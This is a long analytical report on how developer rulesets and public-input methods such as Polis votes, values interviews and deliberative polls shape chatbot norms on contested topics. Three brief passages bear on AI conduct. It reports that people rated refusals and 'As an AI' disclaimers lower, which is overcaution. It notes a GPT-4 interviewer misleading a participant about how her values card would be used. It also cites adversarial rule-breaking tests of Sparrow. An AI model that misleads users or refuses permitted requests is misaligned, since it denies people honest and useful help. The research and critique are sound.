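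The larger contrast, between the developers' focus on harm and the groups' focus on good answers, is largely due to the documents' different purposes. Anthropic used its principles in training to pick the more harmless of two responses, which helps explain why many of them describe harm. Several ask for the less harmful answer in only slightly different ways. If each principle was equally likely to come up in training, this repetition gave harmlessness more weight. The STELA researchers, by contrast, had merged similar rules.

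DeepMind's rules were only one part of Sparrow's training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* explains that raters also picked the best of several replies, which rewarded helpfulness without a written rule. None of the 23 rules requires citations, but Sparrow could search the web and show the passage it had relied on, and this evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. A comparison of rulesets therefore misses that the developers had already built much of what STELA participants asked for when they complained about missing sources.

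The Llama 2 list may be the least suitable for comparison. Bergman and colleagues coded all 11 of its rules as harmless. Their example, a ban on content about weapons development, warfare, self-harm, cutting and eating disorders, closely resembles the wording of Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists prohibited uses of the model and so is bound to be about harm. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) finds that the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid also correspond closely to that policy. But according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta asked the people who wrote sample answers to make them informative, truthful, relevant and clear as well as harmless, and to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

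The developers and the communities agreed on some points. Sparrow's rules already forbade assumptions about the user and claims to have opinions or feelings, though DeepMind's models did not always follow them. DeepMind asked people to steer its models into breaking a particular rule, and then rated the conversations. For the rule on opinions and feelings, 41% of the ratings recorded a violation, compared with 25% for the rule on assumptions.

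Even where the rules overlap, the focus groups gave reasons and examples that a short rule lacks. DeepMind's raters, who all lived in the United Kingdom and were 81% white, often disagreed about whether a reply contained a microaggression. Such a rater might see nothing wrong with the scholarship reply until a participant explained how it could put an applicant off. Bergman and colleagues suggest adding these explanations to raters' guidelines, but haven't tested whether this improves the ratings.

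Anthropic's later rules are closer to what the groups wanted. Anthropic now wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to lean towards giving balanced information on political questions, and to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic. In November 2025, Fortune reported that the company had also told Claude to use neutral terminology and had trained it not to push users to "challenge their perspectives". The STELA participants had a similar wish, which was not to have their beliefs contested.

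## Which rules emerge when large groups vote or are interviewed?

The STELA researchers collected detailed reasons from 44 people but didn't count how many supported each rule. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which tests ways for the public to shape AI, instead had about a thousand Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, without asking anyone to explain a vote. CIP argued that public input was "crucial" if generative AI was going to affect how people work and communicate. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the judgement calls behind the experiment, and a later paper with the same title, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), gives the full method.

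### Proposing and voting

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, since pilot participants without this background submitted off-topic statements. The participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than most Americans. The researchers assumed that the screening would bias the sample little, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people have heard of ChatGPT without discussing it.

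They voted on Polis, an open-source web application that citizens in Taiwan have used to deliberate on the regulation of Uber (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Polis shows each participant short statements one at a time, with the options "agree", "disagree" and "pass". Participants can also add statements for others to vote on. In this experiment they first had to cast 30 votes, which cut down on nonsense and repetition. They did not discuss the statements with one another.

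The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to give the first voters something to vote on, and based seven of them on Anthropic's own principles. One seed asked the AI to be "careful about balancing both sides" on controversial political issues, so they had suggested balance before any participant did. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds affected the outcome much, because participants added so many statements of their own. Still, at least 9 of the 21 seeds reappear among the final 75 principles, some almost word for word. The seed about political balance is not among them, either because it didn't win enough support or because it was removed as a duplicate of a participant's statement.

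Participants contributed 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them, and 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and rules that training could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". It reworded others, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Some of the deleted statements did express norms. Someone who wants a chatbot to report crimes has a view about its duties to the public, even if the model had no way to report anything.

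The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each (the paper gives 34), so a typical participant judged only about an eighth of the 275 statements. Each statement received at most about 140 votes on average.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant did not vote on a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to compress the columns into two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as possible. This produces a map on which people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm called k-means then divides the map into groups. Small and colleagues explain that Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people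 most cleanly.

The American votes produced two groups. Two is the smallest number that Polis can return, so this is weak evidence that the participants were divided. Because each participant had skipped most of the statements, most entries in the table were averages rather than votes. The groups also may not match liberals and conservatives. The researchers decided, partly for privacy reasons, not to break the results down by demographics.

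### Group-aware consensus

The researchers wanted principles that both groups supported, so they ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. To get this score, they multiplied together the rates at which each opinion group agreed with a statement *s*:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

P(agree | group A, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with statement *s*. Each additional group beyond the first two adds another factor. The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees, and 1 if everyone in every group does.

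Statements scoring below about 0.723 did not make it into the constitution. The rates in this table are invented, and group A is assumed to contain four-fifths of the participants:

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.72 | Just misses |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 | Rejected |

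In a simple vote, the three statements would finish close together, and the first would win. Group-aware consensus separates them sharply because a large group can't make up for opposition in a small one. Even if everyone in group A agrees, more than 72% of group B must also agree. Small and colleagues describe this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

Polis also adjusts for small numbers of votes by adding one to the agreements and two to the total votes. If nine people out of ten agree, the agreement rate is 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.9. Passes count as votes, so a statement scores lower when people are unsure about it as well as when they oppose it.

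The drawback is that the score removes any rule that only one group wants. Two statements that the researchers had written as seeds failed for this reason. One put the "collective or common good" ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution therefore has no rule on how to weigh the two, but the issue still arises when someone asks a chatbot whether vaccination should be compulsory.

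Other statements failed because too few people overall agreed with them. These included "AI should have emotion", "AI should be an ordained minister" and one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. "AI should not give advice" also failed, which fits with the STELA participants' dislike of refusals.

The researchers had tagged eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, democracy and the needs of marginalised communities. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the final list, which gives some idea of how much controversy the process removed.

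The cut-off of 0.723 came from matching the length of Anthropic's own list. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that list, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they worried that training might not work as well with a constitution of a very different length. The cut-off fell just above the median score of 0.70, and more of the public's rules would have been included if Anthropic's list had been longer.

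### Merging and rewording

Three people independently merged overlapping statements and then settled their differences. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. They merged one of the ten, a request for balanced information that reflects "both sides of the political spectrum", with two similar statements. The result was a request for information that reflects "all sides of a situation".

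This merged wording, which nobody voted on, is broader because it covers every subject and any number of sides. A voter who wanted to hear both parties' arguments on immigration might not want to hear all sides on whether astronauts landed on the moon.

Merging duplicate statements also hides how many people proposed the same idea. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. But participants saw different statements, and some repeated an idea only because they had not seen it proposed, so the number of repetitions would have been an unreliable measure of support.

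The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, the form Anthropic's training method requires. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This turned a standard that an answer can meet into a scale on which more is always better. A voter who asked for balance may have wanted answers to be balanced enough, but the reworded principle favours the more balanced answer even if the other is already fair to both sides and much easier to read.

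### What did the voters agree on?

Anthropic published the 75 principles and trained a model on them. Five bear directly on contested topics. They tell the model to choose the response that:

- "is most fair and impartial"
- "is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic"
- best provides "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation"
- "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion"
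- "most acknowledges more than one correct answer"

These are close to the STELA rules on impartiality and accuracy. The two projects used different methods and recruited different people, so the resemblance is some evidence that many Americans want chatbots to be impartial and factual.

It is harder to tell what they would want from a particular answer. Of the three answers to the question about women's pay, the short one fits both the principle of keeping to facts rather than opinion and the one calling for "clear and concise answers". The balanced one reflects all sides. The contextual one could be considered the most objective, since it starts by working out which comparison the user is making. In training, the model's choice among them could depend on which principle it happens to be applying. Two people who voted for every principle on the list could also choose different answers.

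Huang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it, that they did not show participants examples of a chatbot's behaviour, and that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. Yet they also suggest that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides", partly because they measured little polarisation. Their index for each statement is

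1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|,

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median was 0.25, the same as for a statement with which 80% agree and 5% disagree.

This is a high level of agreement, but hardly anyone would oppose statements like "The AI should be kind", and many of the statements were of this sort. People can also agree that an AI should be "unbiased" while meaning different things by the word. A conservative and a progressive who both want an unbiased answer about policing may each expect it to be closer to their own view. The votes suggest that a chatbot would break a widely shared norm by openly taking sides, but people could still disagree about whether a given answer had done so.

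### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, similarly question whether everyone who agrees with a statement such as "The AI should be fun" means the same value by it. Their list of vague or puzzling statements isn't entirely fair to the Polis experiment, because it includes "The AI should not give advice", which the experiment had rejected. But the final constitution contains "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", from which a model could learn little.

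Moral Graph Elicitation is a method of asking people what matters in a specific situation. Its developers recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three questions to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third question is what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

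The process took a median of 15 minutes and had four steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its response. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a real choice they have made, or about someone they admire, and what that person paid attention to.
2. The chatbot summarises the answers on a "values card", which has a title and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. If an existing card is close enough, the participant sees that one instead.
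3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from the value on one card to the value on another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
4. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. They then rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, in which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked card.

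Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that people pay attention to when they choose, and that they care about for more than practical reasons. This is narrower than a broad ideal such as fairness. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects a value. They call one value wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what was important about the other or balances it against something else.

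The result was a graph of 85 cards and 100 arrows. In one part of it, participants judged it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to list diverse viewpoints. So people who want a chatbot to reflect "all sides", as the Polis voters did, may still be dissatisfied with an answer that only lists them.

The published transcript of an interview about abortion shows how the method handles disagreement. The participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion because she "would be committing murder". When the chatbot asked about her own life, she described thinking she was pregnant in college and how her faith had matured since. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

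She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. This was misleading, because the researchers were collecting the cards to guide a shared model. The card in the transcript has no exception for other religions. The winning card in this part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience.

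Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a success because they think a slogan often conceals a value that other people can share. They have a point, since more people would probably accept a chatbot that helped a religious girl think through her faith than one that told her what to do. But the participant had proposed that ChatGPT should tell the girl not to have an abortion. The method doesn't count such a norm as a value, so nobody got to vote on it. The agreement therefore resulted partly from what the interviewer had filtered out before the vote.

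Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented. When shown their card between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, one repeating Anthropic's question and one about the abortion prompt. People rated the interviews higher than the Polis votes on all the relevant survey questions, though some of this may reflect how pleasant it is to be asked about one's life for 15 minutes.

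The votes on wisdom are harder to trust. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they concede that a convincing story might sway participants. It would help to know how many people would have approved of the same story with the change reversed.

Klingefjord and colleagues also wanted the method to bring out expertise without deciding in advance who the experts were. In 60 of the interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one card on one question.

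Another test casts doubt on how specific the cards are. Participants saw cards from all three questions and picked the ones they thought wise for their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. But if a card about homework suits the abortion question just as well, it may not give a chatbot much more guidance than the general principles they criticise. The program had chosen to show each participant cards that resembled their own, which probably explains part of the result.

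### Deriving rules from written reasons

Grounded Constitutional AI, the method in *Beyond Preferences*, uses language models to extract rules from explanations that people have already written, so it needs no new votes or interviews.

The paper uses a nonsense prompt to show why explanations matter. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, longer response, it asks what the two odd words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response because they found the request for English dismissive, but a program that saw only this choice might infer that chatbots should give more detail.

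The researchers used two existing datasets. In HelpSteer2, annotators explain why they prefer one answer to another. In PRISM, survey participants describe the principles AI should follow in general. A language model rewrites each explanation or description as one or more candidate rules, and a second program groups rules with similar meanings. The language model then summarises the most typical rules in each group.

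Finally, the researchers score the summaries. For rules from HelpSteer2, the score depends on how well the rule predicts which answers the annotators preferred. PRISM has no such choices to predict, so the researchers favour groups whose rules are closest in meaning, as a rough stand-in for consensus. Similarity in meaning is much weaker evidence of support than a Polis vote, because it shows that several people expressed the same idea in similar terms, but everyone else might reject that idea.

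The researchers kept the top five rules from each source. One is to "Act impartially and without bias", another is to offer "factual and accurate information", and a third is to give "informative and balanced perspectives". Others concern style, such as giving step-by-step instructions.

To test the result, the researchers compared it with ten rules from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers rules from people's choices without using their reasons. Of 51 people who read both lists in full, 41 preferred the grounded list for themselves and 10 preferred the other. On moral grounding, 43 rated the grounded list higher and 2 rated the other higher.

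These results support written reasons less strongly than they appear to. The earlier method used only HelpSteer2, and nearly all the rules it produced were about style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer". The grounded list also drew on PRISM. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded list, so the general statements in PRISM may account for most of the difference.

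When another 50 people rated the rules one at a time, those from the earlier method scored higher on fairness, at 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08 for the other rules. Accuracy was the most common reason people gave for preferring one whole list to the other, but the accuracy rule ranked only tenth of 20 in the individual ratings. How important a rule seems depends partly on what people compare it with.

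Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, a difference that matters for every method that asks people for general rules. Some of this gap must arise because many everyday prompts give annotators no reason to mention fairness. But people may also think of impartiality mainly when asked for principles, and judge actual answers by other standards. Mentions of accuracy seem to depend less on how researchers ask, since related words appear in 33.1% of the PRISM descriptions and 25.1% of the HelpSteer2 explanations.

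## What do people in other countries ask for, and does deliberation change it?

The STELA focus groups, the Polis vote and the interviews about values all took place in the United States, and only the focus groups let participants discuss their views. In October 2023, Meta sponsored a larger exercise that also covered Brazil, Germany and Spain and measured opinions before and after a weekend of discussion. It used deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed and his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs.

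### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think about a question if they had time to learn about it and hear other views, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now, even if they have never considered the question before. The organisers survey a sample that resembles the population, recruited either at random or by matching on traits such as age and education. Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to a panel of competing experts. Afterwards they take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without the briefing, discussions or expert panel, so the organisers can distinguish the effect of the event from that of, for example, a big news story about AI that weekend.

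*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in Meta's case. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in the four countries, a third of whom were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept 1,502 as controls. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. The small groups met by video on a Stanford platform whose software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet participants and intervenes when someone is uncivil. They worked through 38 proposals, using materials that an advisory committee had checked.

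Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and consider them generalisable to each country's population, but that seems too strong. Fewer than one in ten of YouGov's interviewees took part, and those who did knew chatbots unusually well. About 60% of the American participants and 62% of the Germans had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, cite surveys from almost a year later in which only 33% of American adults and 25% of Germans had used such a chatbot. Like the participants, the controls had said they were interested, so comparing the two groups is safer than generalising to everybody.

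### What participants supported

The table gives the percentage of participants who supported each proposal before and after the weekend. An asterisk means their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed by a significantly different amount from the control group's.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources: only peer-reviewed science or major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65* |
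| Sources: mainly global authorities, such as the WHO | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
| Sources: mainly the user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51* | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |
| Perspectives: international organisations, even against local views | 70 → 62* | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55* | 52 → 55 |
| Perspectives: national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
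| Perspectives: national organisations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68* | 51 → 62 |
| Perspectives: local organisations, whatever their human rights record | 46 → 46 | 25 → 27 | 33 → 29 | 33 → 41 |
| Perspectives: local organisations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 58 → 57 | 57 → 68* | 55 → 64 | 50 → 63 |
| Perspectives: the country where the chatbot was created | 72 → 77 | 41 → 51* | 39 → 48 | 45 → 58 |
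| Perspectives: local media and national guidance, even against the maker's values | 67 → 62 | 68 → 71 | 69 → 75 | 58 → 64 |
| Offence: an entertaining character may give offensive responses | 52 → 46 | 38 → 45 | 43 → 49 | 45 → 53 |
| Offence: an assistant may give them | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Offence: any chatbot may give them if users are informed | 56 → 50* | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
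| Offence: chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66 → 73 | 61 → 66 | 68 → 66 | 63 → 67 |

After the discussions, every kind of source had majority support in every country. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which wrote the educational materials and analysed a sample of the conversations, found widespread agreement that chatbots should cite their sources. The STELA participants asked for this too, so this norm, at least, seems to hold beyond the United States.

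Most participants did not want a chatbot to treat every established view alike. The human rights condition made the biggest difference to their answers. In Germany, 30% wanted chatbots to draw on national organisations whatever their record, but 70% did once the proposal excluded views that conflict with fundamental rights or marginalise some groups. The gap was 34 percentage points in Spain, 24 in the United States and 18 in Brazil.

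The condition's meaning is less clear for an answer about abortion, where one side appeals to a woman's rights and the other to a right to life. According to BIT, many groups treated respect for human rights as a baseline but had trouble deciding which ideas are "widely accepted".

Brazil is harder to interpret. BIT calls it an outlier because Brazilians stressed local perspectives in the discussions, and their support for international perspectives fell. But in the final survey they were the least keen on local organisations that respect human rights, and by far the keenest on perspectives from the country where the chatbot was created. The wording of that last proposal may explain some of this. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses the American results as a benchmark for AI's influence on people's opinions, quotes it as saying that chatbots should give the trade-offs "from the country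 in which they were created". Some participants may have taken "they" to mean the trade-offs rather than the chatbots.

Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could approve of several that conflict. Most German participants supported using international perspectives even when these conflict with local ones, and most also supported citing local media and national guidance even when these conflict with the AI maker's values. The ratings don't show whether international perspectives or local sources should take priority in a single answer about immigration.

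The proposals about offence covered responses given "in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive", so they combined manner with topic. Someone who wants a chatbot to discuss abortion frankly but never to tell a cruel joke about it couldn't express that with a yes or a no. The low support for offensive assistants, between 33% and 41%, therefore doesn't show that people want chatbots to avoid contested topics.

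### Did the discussions change their minds?

To separate the effect of the event from other changes, Chang and colleagues calculated a difference in differences:

(participants' rating after − before) − (controls' rating after − before)

Across the table's three subjects, the largest value was for Germans on using national organisations as the main source. The participants' average rose from 5.32 to about 5.80, while the controls' fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference between these changes is 0.48 + 0.53, or about 1.01 points, and more than half of it comes from the controls, who had no discussions. The two groups had also started well apart, as they did on 13 of the 36 proposals Chang and colleagues compared in Germany, so some of the change could be unusually high and low averages drifting towards the middle.

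Of the 56 changes in the table, 8 differed significantly from the control group's. Chang and colleagues tested each change at the 5% level, so we would expect about three to differ by chance. Five of the eight were in Germany and Spain, two in Brazil and one in the United States.

The control group's ratings sometimes changed more than the participants' did. In the United States, the control group's rating for letting an assistant give offensive responses fell by 0.58 points, compared with 0.14 among those who had spent a weekend discussing it. Without a control group, a drop of 0.58 among the participants would have looked like an effect of deliberation.

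A higher percentage doesn't always mean that people were persuaded. Among Germans, support for entertaining characters that may give offensive responses rose by 7 points, but the average rating hardly changed (4.88 before deliberation and 4.86 after). Opposition also rose, by 3 points, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 13% to 5% as people who had no opinion came to support or oppose the idea.

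Deliberation may still have had effects that the forum was too small to detect. American support for three of the proposals on perspectives rose 11 to 13 points while the control group's barely changed, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Discussion had more effect on other subjects. Among the remaining proposals, mostly about privacy, humanlike chatbots and relationships, 22 of 88 changes differed significantly from the controls'. The largest was in Brazil, where participants turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Perhaps they learned something about how chatbots use data, whereas most people already have some idea of whether they trust the WHO or their national press.

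Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that stayed the same are also informative, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a fair point in favour of the method. But because those opinions stayed the same, a developer who wanted to know which sources people trust would have learned nearly as much from the first survey, at a fraction of the cost.

### Should answers differ from place to place?

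Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people took part, with another 1,033 in a control group. The participants discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, so most of the proposals have little to do with contested topics.

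Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents tailored to their culture or region more than standardised ones. They also supported agents that remember past conversations, as long as users control this.

Tailoring an answer on a contested topic could mean several things. If someone in Lagos asks why women earn less than men, a tailored answer might use Nigerian wage figures and discuss Nigerian employers. This is contextualisation, and probably nobody would object to it. A tailored answer might also present the prevailing local view of women's work as the correct one, which would favour the local majority over everyone who disagrees, including many of the women the question is about. Meta's summary does not distinguish between these kinds of tailoring. The human rights condition that was very popular in 2023 would allow contextualisation but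 perhaps not an answer that endorses the local view.

### Meta's part in the forums

Meta paid for the 2023 forum and selected the four countries, all of which have large numbers of Meta users. So the results can't represent the whole world, and Chang and colleagues describe the forum as four independent deliberations. Meta's Broxmeyer (2024) says in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the company published the results for other companies, researchers and governments to use. There is no obvious sign that Meta's funding distorted the numbers. Stanford directed the design, and its report includes the control group's figures, which show how little some opinions moved.

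A sponsor can influence which questions people discuss and how the answers are summed up. The 2023 proposals covered twelve subjects, from romance with chatbots to the use of personal data, but not whether a chatbot should take sides or give its own opinion on a political issue. The two summaries of the 2024 forum also differ in emphasis. Meta writes that the results broadly support "a vision for personalized AI" and then mentions "personal superintelligence". Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* leads with transparency, consent and privacy, and adds that participants were less comfortable with agents acting on their own if this was not transparent to them. Both summaries fit what participants said, but they would lead to rather different products.

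The next forum, in November 2025, had several corporate partners, including Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes its subject as how people want to use agents, so it also left contested topics aside.

### Accuracy before fairness

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran their own survey in March 2024, with 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany. They asked how important four criteria were in choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

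| Criterion | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People in both countries rated accuracy and safety above reducing bias, and gave their lowest rating to an AI that promotes an "aspirational view of society". That criterion still scored above the midpoint of 4. People who wanted a strictly neutral AI should have rated it low, since promoting such a view requires someone to decide which values are positive.

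Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the higher American ratings to the country's greater involvement with AI. They might be right, but two countries are too few to test the idea, and the samples came from different survey companies. The differences within each country are more useful. People on the left cared more about reducing bias than people on the right, and women cared more than men. People who supported free speech more strongly also tended to be slightly more supportive of reducing bias, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the opposite.

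Their item on bias concerned fairness between groups of people. A conservative who rated it low may still have wanted a chatbot to be fair to conservatives. The STELA researchers counted both this political fairness and fairness between groups as impartiality, but support for one is poor evidence of support for the other.

### How people rate answers on controversial subjects

The PRISM dataset, from which Grounded Constitutional AI took some of its rules, lets researchers compare what people say they want with how they rate real answers. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In a survey, most participants agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on the importance of value alignment, roughly whether a model's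 answers reflect the user's own values. The average was 54, with answers spread widely on either side.

The participants then held up to six conversations each, two of them about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people had called important in the survey and those they credited when explaining their choices. They suggest that the particular conversation, the model or the task design may be responsible.

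People gave lower ratings to replies containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and still lower ratings to refusals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the STELA groups, who wanted chatbots to keep their opinions to themselves. Someone who asks whether euthanasia is wrong can dislike the disclaimer because it delays or replaces the answer, without wanting to know what the chatbot thinks. The effect was also measured across all conversations, not only the controversial ones, and together with formatting, length and similar features it explains just 6% of the variation in ratings.

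For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. That leaves little room to explain both sides of a debate like abortion, so PRISM is a poor test of whether people like balance or context.

People who ask the same thing can still want different answers. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of conversations in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants opened with some version of "Does God exist?", and their ratings still differed. In written comments, some participants wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them, and others wanted neutrality. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being rated highest when it appeared beside three others chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. But 45% is well above the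 25% expected by chance, and much of the disagreement may have been about style.

PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western slant and lack of diverse values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi and Portuguese. These datasets can help developers adapt models to more places but mainly record preferences rather than norms.

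### Is the demand for impartiality general?

The widest search for shared norms is Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) began in 2025. Participants recruited online spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and responding to one another's views on a discussion platform, according to CIP's *Global Dialogues*. For the first year, CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds and more than 10,000 people.

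CIP found widespread concern about fairness and misinformation across cultures, and strong preferences for transparency and explanation. This fits the other evidence on accuracy. But "fairness" is as vague here as "unbiased" was in the Polis vote. People worried about fairness could just as well be thinking of an algorithm that rejects loan applications as of an answer on immigration.

The dialogues also cover how chatbots affect people's opinions. In CIP's index, 44.5% said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. Chatbots could make people more certain by flattering them or by giving them good evidence, and the figures cannot separate the two. The figures also don't show that people wanted to become more certain.

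CIP's direct work on political bias was in the United States. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging bias, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) also tested its standard of neutrality on Americans, and it calls for trials in other countries.

The demand for accuracy and sources looks general, at least among people who join online panels. The demand for political impartiality may be general too, but hardly any researchers have asked about it outside the United States. Those who do will need to choose new topics. In PRISM, participants from every other region brought up abortion less often than Americans did. An answer that balances Democrats against Republicans would also be of little use to someone asking about caste in India or the monarchy in Spain.

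## What should an answer do when impartiality, accuracy and context conflict?

The people in these studies asked for impartiality, accuracy and context, usually in separate rules. A chatbot has to apply all the rules to the same answer, and sometimes it can't follow one without neglecting another. Impartiality alone can mean at least four things:

- The chatbot gives no opinion of its own.
- It gives each side about the same space.
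- It treats groups of people equally.
- It avoids wording that favours one side, such as "illegal aliens", a term that STELA's Latina/o/x groups objected to.

An answer can be impartial in some ways and not in others. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should deport more people. A chatbot could give each side three sentences and offer no opinion, but write "illegal aliens" throughout. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) suggests that a chatbot should express a similar sentiment whether a user asks how it feels about Donald Trump or Barack Obama. That would treat the two men equally, but the chatbot would still be giving opinions. Equal space for each side can also conflict with equal treatment of groups. If a user asks whether women should mostly be homemakers, an answer that gives both sides equal space will spend half of it arguing that men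 and women should have different roles.

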